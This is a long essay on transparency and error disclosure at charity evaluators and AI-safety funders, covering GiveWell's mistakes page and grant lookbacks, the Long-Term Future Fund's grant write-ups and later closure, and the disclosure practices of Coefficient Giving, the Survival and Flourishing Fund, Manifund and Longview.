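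Each entry has a date range and a title, followed by a section headed "How we fell short" and another on GiveWell's response, usually with the date it was posted. GiveWell adds later updates underneath and links to four older versions of the page. Some updates record fixes that it only partly kept up. In 2011 GiveWell found that it had misread a charity's budget when it made a $125,000 grant, and planned to have a second employee check the source of every key figure before publication. In 2016 it added that this check sometimes happened after publication.

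The first major entry concerns unpublished research. From early 2016 GiveWell reviewed the evidence on many programmes to decide which to study further, but kept the vast majority of this work in internal documents because it preferred to spend time on new opportunities rather than on publication. It doubted that publishing the work would have changed any recommendation, but still called the backlog a substantial failure of transparency, partly because writing up research for publication had occasionally changed its conclusions. In 2018 it promised progress in 2020, but it did not post the next update until September 2023.

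GiveWell published 50 grant pages between February and September 2025, more than in all of 2024. But 22 pages were still unpublished in November 2025, more than three months after GiveWell had approved the grants, including 8 for grants it had approved more than six months earlier. It now requires researchers to have a first draft of the page ready when they ask for approval. Open Philanthropy had instead separated public write-ups from funding decisions in 2016.

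### The bed-net calculation

An entry on bed nets gives the figures behind one error. GiveWell funds campaigns that hand out insecticide-treated nets, and the benefit depends on how many people would have got nets anyway. GiveWell had assumed that 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo would, based on trials from about 30 years earlier. It later concluded that 25% to 50% of children under three might get nets from other sources, such as clinics, and that about 15% of everyone older would.

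To estimate the effect, GiveWell assumed that half of a campaign's benefits come from reaching children under three and half from reaching everyone else. It had already excluded 5% of people from its original estimate, so it counted only the increase above 5%, as a share of the remaining 95%:

- If 25% of the youngest children would get nets anyway, the loss is 0.5 × 20/95 + 0.5 × 10/95, or about 16%.
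- If 50% would, the loss is 0.5 × 45/95 + 0.5 × 10/95, or about 29%.

Anyone can check this arithmetic or try other assumptions. If children under three accounted for 70% of the benefits, for example, the larger loss would be about 36%. But most of the difference between the old estimate and the new ones depends on the range of 25% to 50%, and readers can't judge whether that range is right because GiveWell took it from an unpublished internal analysis.

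In its December 2025 report, GiveWell updated its estimates using surveys and discussions with people involved. It estimated that 28% of children under five in the Democratic Republic of Congo would use nets without a campaign, and between 23% and 29% in the three other countries it examined. The update lowered its estimates of cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25% but changed no grant decision.

### Who finds the errors

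Outsiders found some of the errors on the mistakes page. In 2018 the charity programme Deworm the World told GiveWell that a spreadsheet had counted one funding gap twice, which had made the grant GiveWell recommended for the programme $100,000 too large. In 2011 an Australian donor pointed out that GiveWell was wrong to say individuals in Australia could deduct gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation from their taxes. Both were correcting facts about their own situation. Charities that depend on GiveWell's money may be less willing to criticise its judgment, and in July 2024 GiveWell began sending anonymous surveys to people it had worked with during grant investigations.

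GiveWell first noticed the bed-net problem through "red teaming", a deliberate search for flaws in its own work. In 2023 its staff examined its four top charities this way and spoke to outside experts. Two of the experts, Justin Cohen of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and David McGuire of the Innovative Vector Control Consortium, suggested that GiveWell's assumptions about how long nets last were too optimistic or out of date.

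The exercise identified 4 mistakes and 10 other issues. GiveWell's later rough guess was that the exercise led to about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the change came from comparing several sources on deaths and disease instead of relying on one. For example, GiveWell found that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes there.

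GiveWell had also tried paying the public for criticism. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to increase well-being, criticised GiveWell's analysis of deworming. GiveWell assumed that the economic benefits of treating children for worms stayed constant over time, but the researchers argued that they decline. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, this decline would reduce the total benefit by 60%. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. It gave the institute $20,000 and opened a contest for critiques of its other analyses.

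The Change Our Mind contest drew 49 entries, GiveWell reported (Arjmand 2022, *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*). A researcher found 100 separate suggestions in them and set up a system to track each one. Two entries won $20,000 each. In one, Noah Haber argued that ranking programmes by estimated value favours those with uncertain estimates, because errors in their favour push some to the top. In the other, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present proposed changes to the analysis of Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme that installs chlorine dispensers where people collect water. GiveWell expected these changes to shift its estimate by 5% to 10%.

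GiveWell did not expect the contest to change which charities it recommended, but called the contest its most successful attempt so far to get criticism from the public. In 2017, Karnofsky had struggled to recall a useful comment from an unexpected source. The contest suggests that strangers can contribute more if they have a prize, a specific question and a spreadsheet to work on. Some readers wanted it to cover more. One hoped GiveWell would consider whether economic growth does more good than health programmes, or whether aid props up dictators, though another thought the question about dictators was largely within the contest's scope.

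Several entrants proposed things GiveWell was already doing, because they could not tell this from its spreadsheets. GiveWell concluded that it was good at publishing information but needed to make its reasoning easier to understand. In 2023 it began adding summaries of key assumptions and uncertainties to its research and grant pages.

### Checking past grants

On 9 July 2025 GiveWell published its first two "lookbacks", which compare a grant's expected results with what GiveWell believes happened. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* now gives corrected figures. GiveWell had expected its first $17 million for New Incentives to prevent about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child fell by half. It had expected a vitamin A grant to Helen Keller Intl in Nigeria to prevent 2,200 deaths and now estimates 450, because fewer children lacked vitamin A than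 it had thought and more would have received supplements without the grant.

GiveWell first claimed that $120 million in grants to New Incentives had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths. On 21 July it found an error in the calculation, and it later raised the estimate to about 45,000. It also called its original framing misleading, because the total included money that New Incentives had not yet spent and children it had not yet enrolled. The uncorrected version, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), remains online with a notice about the error. GiveWell did not add the error to its mistakes page when it updated the page that November.

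A reader named Nick had spent 90 minutes checking the figure of 27,000 and thought it was about twice the plausible number. His calculation used only the 1.5 million children enrolled in a single year. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that the grants would cover about 6.3 million children over several years, which raised the maximum in Nick's calculation to about 60,000 deaths. GiveWell then made the enrolment figure clearer. Even with the right enrolment figure, Nick could not have caught the error this way, because 27,000 and 45,000 are both below 60,000.

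Hassenfeld said in the June 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* that GiveWell had taken so long to review grants systematically partly because it is hard to gather and interpret information afterwards. One of the later lookbacks concerned Dispensers for Safe Water. GiveWell had expected about half of the people the programme served to chlorinate their water, but the true share was closer to a sixth. Evidence Action, the charity running the programme, had reported much higher use based on its own monitoring. The first warning came from a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya that happened to cover some of the same areas. Further checks suggested that the charity's data collectors had not followed the written procedure, probably when choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. The contest winners had examined the published analysis of this programme in 2022 and found improvements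 worth 5% to 10%, but the larger error was in the data collected in the villages.

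## 2018 to 2026: Effective-altruist and AI-safety funders adopt some of the practices

Giving What We Can keeps a public list of its mistakes, as GiveWell does. It publishes the list to acknowledge how its errors affected other people, explain problems they may have noticed, and help them judge whether it has done enough in response. It mainly includes errors that affected outsiders, leaves out projects that were merely inefficient, and describes what it did about each problem. GiveWell makes similar choices, but Giving What We Can doesn't credit GiveWell with the idea, so the resemblance is the only sign of influence.

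The entries in Giving What We Can's list of mistakes range from a signup form that was broken for two weeks in 2017 to a $96 million error in the donation total on the front page. That error came from a single recurring donation that was misreported from 2014 to 2023. Giving What We Can corrected its records and set up an alert for very large reported donations. It also admitted that it had recommended charities without listing the evaluators it relied on. As part of its response, it began evaluating the evaluators, and this work led it to criticise GiveWell's grant pages in 2025. The list was last updated in April 2023, so readers can't tell whether Giving What We Can has made no serious mistakes since then or has stopped listing them.

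### The Long-Term Future Fund explains its grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explained AI-safety grants in much more detail. It covered one round of small grants, mostly to individuals. A committee recommended the grants, and the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) checked and paid them.

The committee first announced recommendations worth $923,150 for the round, but the fund's final published total is $875,150 because CEA did not fund two of the grants. One was $20,000 for a project on preventing burnout among people working on effective altruism and catastrophic risks. It failed the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA later turned down a revised version as outside the fund's historical scope. The other was $28,000 to give medallists at mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel meant to teach scientific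 thinking. Private donors paid for both projects, the second before CEA had reached a decision.

The committee member most in favor of a grant usually wrote it up, and the write-ups varied greatly in length. Matt Wage covered a $40,000 grant for AI strategy research in two sentences, one explaining what the money was for and one mentioning the recipient's past work and recommendations from several people the committee trusted. Alex Zhu gave the same two reasons for each of three $30,000 grants, that the research looked promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from talking to the recipient. Zhu also disclosed having founded a company with one of the recipients.

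Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, wrote far more. He thought funders in effective altruism gave applicants too little feedback, and he wanted to explain "the real reasons" for each grant along with his biggest hesitations. He added that some grants would have been easier to defend in public with arguments that had not driven his decisions.

One of these grants gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was trying to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings so that designers could limit that impact. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new ideas. But he thought this line of research was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were more optimistic, and said he probably wouldn't have otherwise. He was least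 sure about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety. He had not looked closely at the reviews of Lummis's work, and accepted less checking because the sum was small.

Readers could see how much Habryka had relied on other people's opinions, but they usually couldn't check those opinions because he didn't name the people. They could still compare some of his statements with what he did later. In April, he had read only a little of Tegan McCaslin's research on AI forecasting, and wrote that he would want to read much more before renewing the $30,000 grant for independent research. The fund gave McCaslin another $40,000 that November, after Habryka had seen early drafts on two subjects and thought both were promising.

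He also added a note about the largest grant, $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The centre gave LessWrong operational support, which technically made him the centre's employee. He felt free to criticise it, but was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of people who worked one floor away.

### Praise and hostile comments

The report drew more than 100 comments. One reader found it more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report. Another disagreed with some of the decisions but thought much better of the fund for explaining them. Others criticised individual recipients, sometimes rudely. One commenter tried to make the discussion less personal by rewriting the complaints as general rules: grantmakers should not fund their friends, the fund should not print books that no professional had edited, and money for people recovering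 from burnout should come from somewhere else.

The last two complaints were about the two projects that CEA did not fund, and CEA eventually gave much the same reason as the complaint for rejecting the burnout project. CEA may have reached that view independently, since its first objection was legal. Still, the explanations had allowed strangers to identify grants that CEA, the fund's host, would also object to.

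Several readers worried about how the comments would affect future reports. One thought that having to defend 14 detailed write-ups, as Habryka now did, would discourage anyone from writing more. Another expected that people would become less willing to serve as grantmakers, publish their reasons or answer questions, and that grantees would be less likely to agree to public discussion of their work. This reader compared the critics to a parent who, when a grown child finally calls, complains that the child doesn't call more often. Others replied that grantmakers needed all the criticism they could get. Habryka, who was happy with the discussion overall, said people should be free to give their first reactions, even if they couldn't turn them into a policy.

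He was less willing to discuss rejections. When a reader asked for a list of the runners-up, Habryka said he wasn't comfortable naming unsuccessful applicants without asking them, and suggested adding a tick box to the application form. With the owner's permission, he did publish his criticism of one applicant, a hotel in Blackpool offering free accommodation to people working on effective-altruist projects. Habryka had thought the hotel was too eager for press coverage. The owner corrected him, as the people concerned had corrected several of GiveWell's errors. Journalists had turned up uninvited, the owner told him, and the hotel had since refused about twenty requests. Habryka withdrew most of the point.

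### From write-ups to a database

The next reports were shorter. *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka's report on the November 2019 round, gave most of the 15 grants only a paragraph or two. He said the managers had been busy with restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope, and he hoped to add fuller explanations within a few weeks. He did not mention the hostile comments, so there is no direct evidence that the comments led to shorter write-ups.

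A reader of this report noticed that it listed one grant as both $23,000 and $20,000 and gave the wrong description for another. Habryka corrected both entries but left the total at $471,000, which had counted the first grant as $23,000. The listed grants now add up to $468,000.

EA Funds, the part of CEA that housed the fund, later replaced these reports with a public database. EA Funds thought the reports had been excellent but took the managers too much time. The database gives each grant's recipient, amount and fund, along with a summary of the project, but not the managers' doubts about it.

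The Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, promises to bring back some of the explanations. EA Funds will keep the database for public grants and plans quarterly reports with representative write-ups, breakdowns by subject and grant size, and figures on how quickly it answers applicants. If the fund and a grantee agree that a project needs privacy, the grant will appear only in the totals. The first report is due by the end of 2026, and EA Funds has asked people to judge the new fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement.

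Writing up a few sample grants would take much less work than explaining every grant. But if the fund chooses the samples itself, it can leave out grants that are hard to defend. Choosing them at random would avoid this problem, at least for the public grants. Regular reports are evidently still possible within EA Funds, since another of its funds, the Animal Welfare Fund, published one for April to June 2025 and another for the rest of the year.

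### Coefficient Giving's current rules

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well". It still values openness and sharing its reasoning, but no longer treats them as central to its identity. In its early years it had even published the possible drawbacks of new employees. When it hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its work on farm animals, it wrote that he might be too inexperienced, since he was a couple of years out of law school. Alexander Berger recalled this worry in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and credited Bollard's team with improving the lives of billions of animals.

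By 2024 Open Philanthropy was already writing less about each grant. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, communications staff drafted a description of the grant and the reasons for it. The grant's investigator approved the text and could also send it to the grantee for suggestions. Some pages then waited in a backlog.

Coefficient Giving stopped routinely publishing even these short pages in mid-2025, though the old ones remain online. Each of its funds now has its own grants database instead of a single central one, and these databases include the vast majority of grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, but Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement. It also sometimes groups similar grants together. In rare cases it omits a grant because publication could endanger the grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective.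 It says politically and legally sensitive work is a particular concern.

These rules are clearer than the 2016 policy about what to expect, but outsiders still can't count the omissions. They also know less about each new grant, and there are now many more grants. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

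Personal connections are another gap. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the public summary of its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many employees are involved with, or personally close to, organisations that benefit from its grants. The summary does not identify the grants that involve such ties. In his letter, Berger praised MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019, and disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined its staff in December.

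### What other AI-safety funders disclose

Other funders publish different parts of their grant decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises recommendations for donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. The table draws on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which covers grants up to June 2026.

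| Funder | Recipients and amounts | Reasons | Who chose the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Most of $34.33 million in recommendations, with each group of evaluators' contribution | A short purpose, usually "general support" | Nine of the twelve evaluators are named, but not matched to particular grants |
| Manifund | All 331 regrants, worth $5.1 million | Extracts from regrantors' comments on the largest projects | The regrantor is named for every grant |

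The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its method more fully than its decisions. Each evaluator estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, then revises the estimates after discussion with the others. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the grants from the estimates and his settings. The method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others are not. Evaluators can publicly disown a recommendation, and the fund marks disowned recommendations with asterisks. Ovelle Bio, a company recommended for $667,000, has two asterisks, so at least two evaluators objected. The fund doesn't publish their names or their reasons.

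The published figures are still detailed enough for outsiders to analyse. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the grants by subject and found that about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. Readers can also partly check for conflicts of interest. Two of the named evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1,607,000. Both sat on the main panel, which contributed only $46,000 of this. The rest came from a separate panel of three people, one of whom is anonymous, so readers can't check whether that person had any ties to the institute.

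Manifund makes it easier to hold one person responsible for a grant. Its largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000, wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply, and Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, said its work had suggested new research topics to him. Joel Becker gave another group $150,000 and said colleagues had influenced his assessment "extremely heavily". Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. These comments are informal and vary in length, but readers can see whose judgment they are relying on and sometimes what might have biased it.

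Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, discloses much less to the public. It reports on its *Frontier AI Fund* page that the fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, and offers the full report on those grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Those donors can hold Longview to account for their own money, but researchers, smaller donors and rejected applicants can't learn from the report.

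### The dispute over short write-ups

Readers who defended Habryka's long explanations in 2019 saw uses for them beyond catching bad grants. One argued that the movement had too few people able to assess projects, and that published reasoning taught outsiders what grantmakers looked for. Another had learned from the explanations what kinds of projects the fund might support. Applicants also have an interest in knowing how funders decide. In the comments on the November report, a reader complained that large donors were "not very forthcoming" about their decisions, and said around half of the seven or so organisations they knew well were frustrated with the funding situation.

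Funders answer that writing explanations takes time away from finding and making grants. This argument is strongest for small grants, where a day of writing may be a noticeable part of the cost. Yet the most detailed explanations came from a fund whose recommendations in April 2019 averaged about $40,000. Coefficient Giving's technical AI-safety grants in 2025 averaged up to $785,000, nearly twenty times as much. A page on each would cost very little by comparison, but few people can write it, and Berger wrote that grantmakers' time already limits how many new organisations Coefficient Giving can help create.

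Paying people for the work might ease the shortage. In 2019 a reader suggested paying someone at the Long-Term Future Fund to answer questions about its grants, but Habryka doubted it would make much difference. In 2026 he started *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where evaluators advise large donors and receive 2% of the money they recommend. The payment is for recommendations, which may not include public explanations.

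Hiring more staff would not remove the risks of harassment and political opposition that Karnofsky had raised in 2016. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave a related reason for leaving. He wrote that some of the grants that excited him most, including work close to policy and advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and that he found himself adjusting what he was willing to consider. Publishing details of unusual grants could add to that pressure by making them more visible.

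These are good reasons to keep some details private, but they also protect grants that would look bad for other reasons. An independent auditor with confidential access to a random sample of grants, including unpublished ones, could help distinguish legitimate privacy from concealment. The auditor could report how many grants were missing from the databases, whether staff had declared their personal ties, and whether the stated reasons matched the internal ones. The audit would take some of the funder's time, and grantees would have to trust another outsider with their secrets. Readers would also learn less about how to judge a project than they did from Habryka's write-ups.

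The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund shows why an audit might be useful. The fund planned to distribute its remaining money, about $2.8 million, to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka was a manager of the fund and had founded Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader welcomed this but said the more important bias was in who would receive the grants, since many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.
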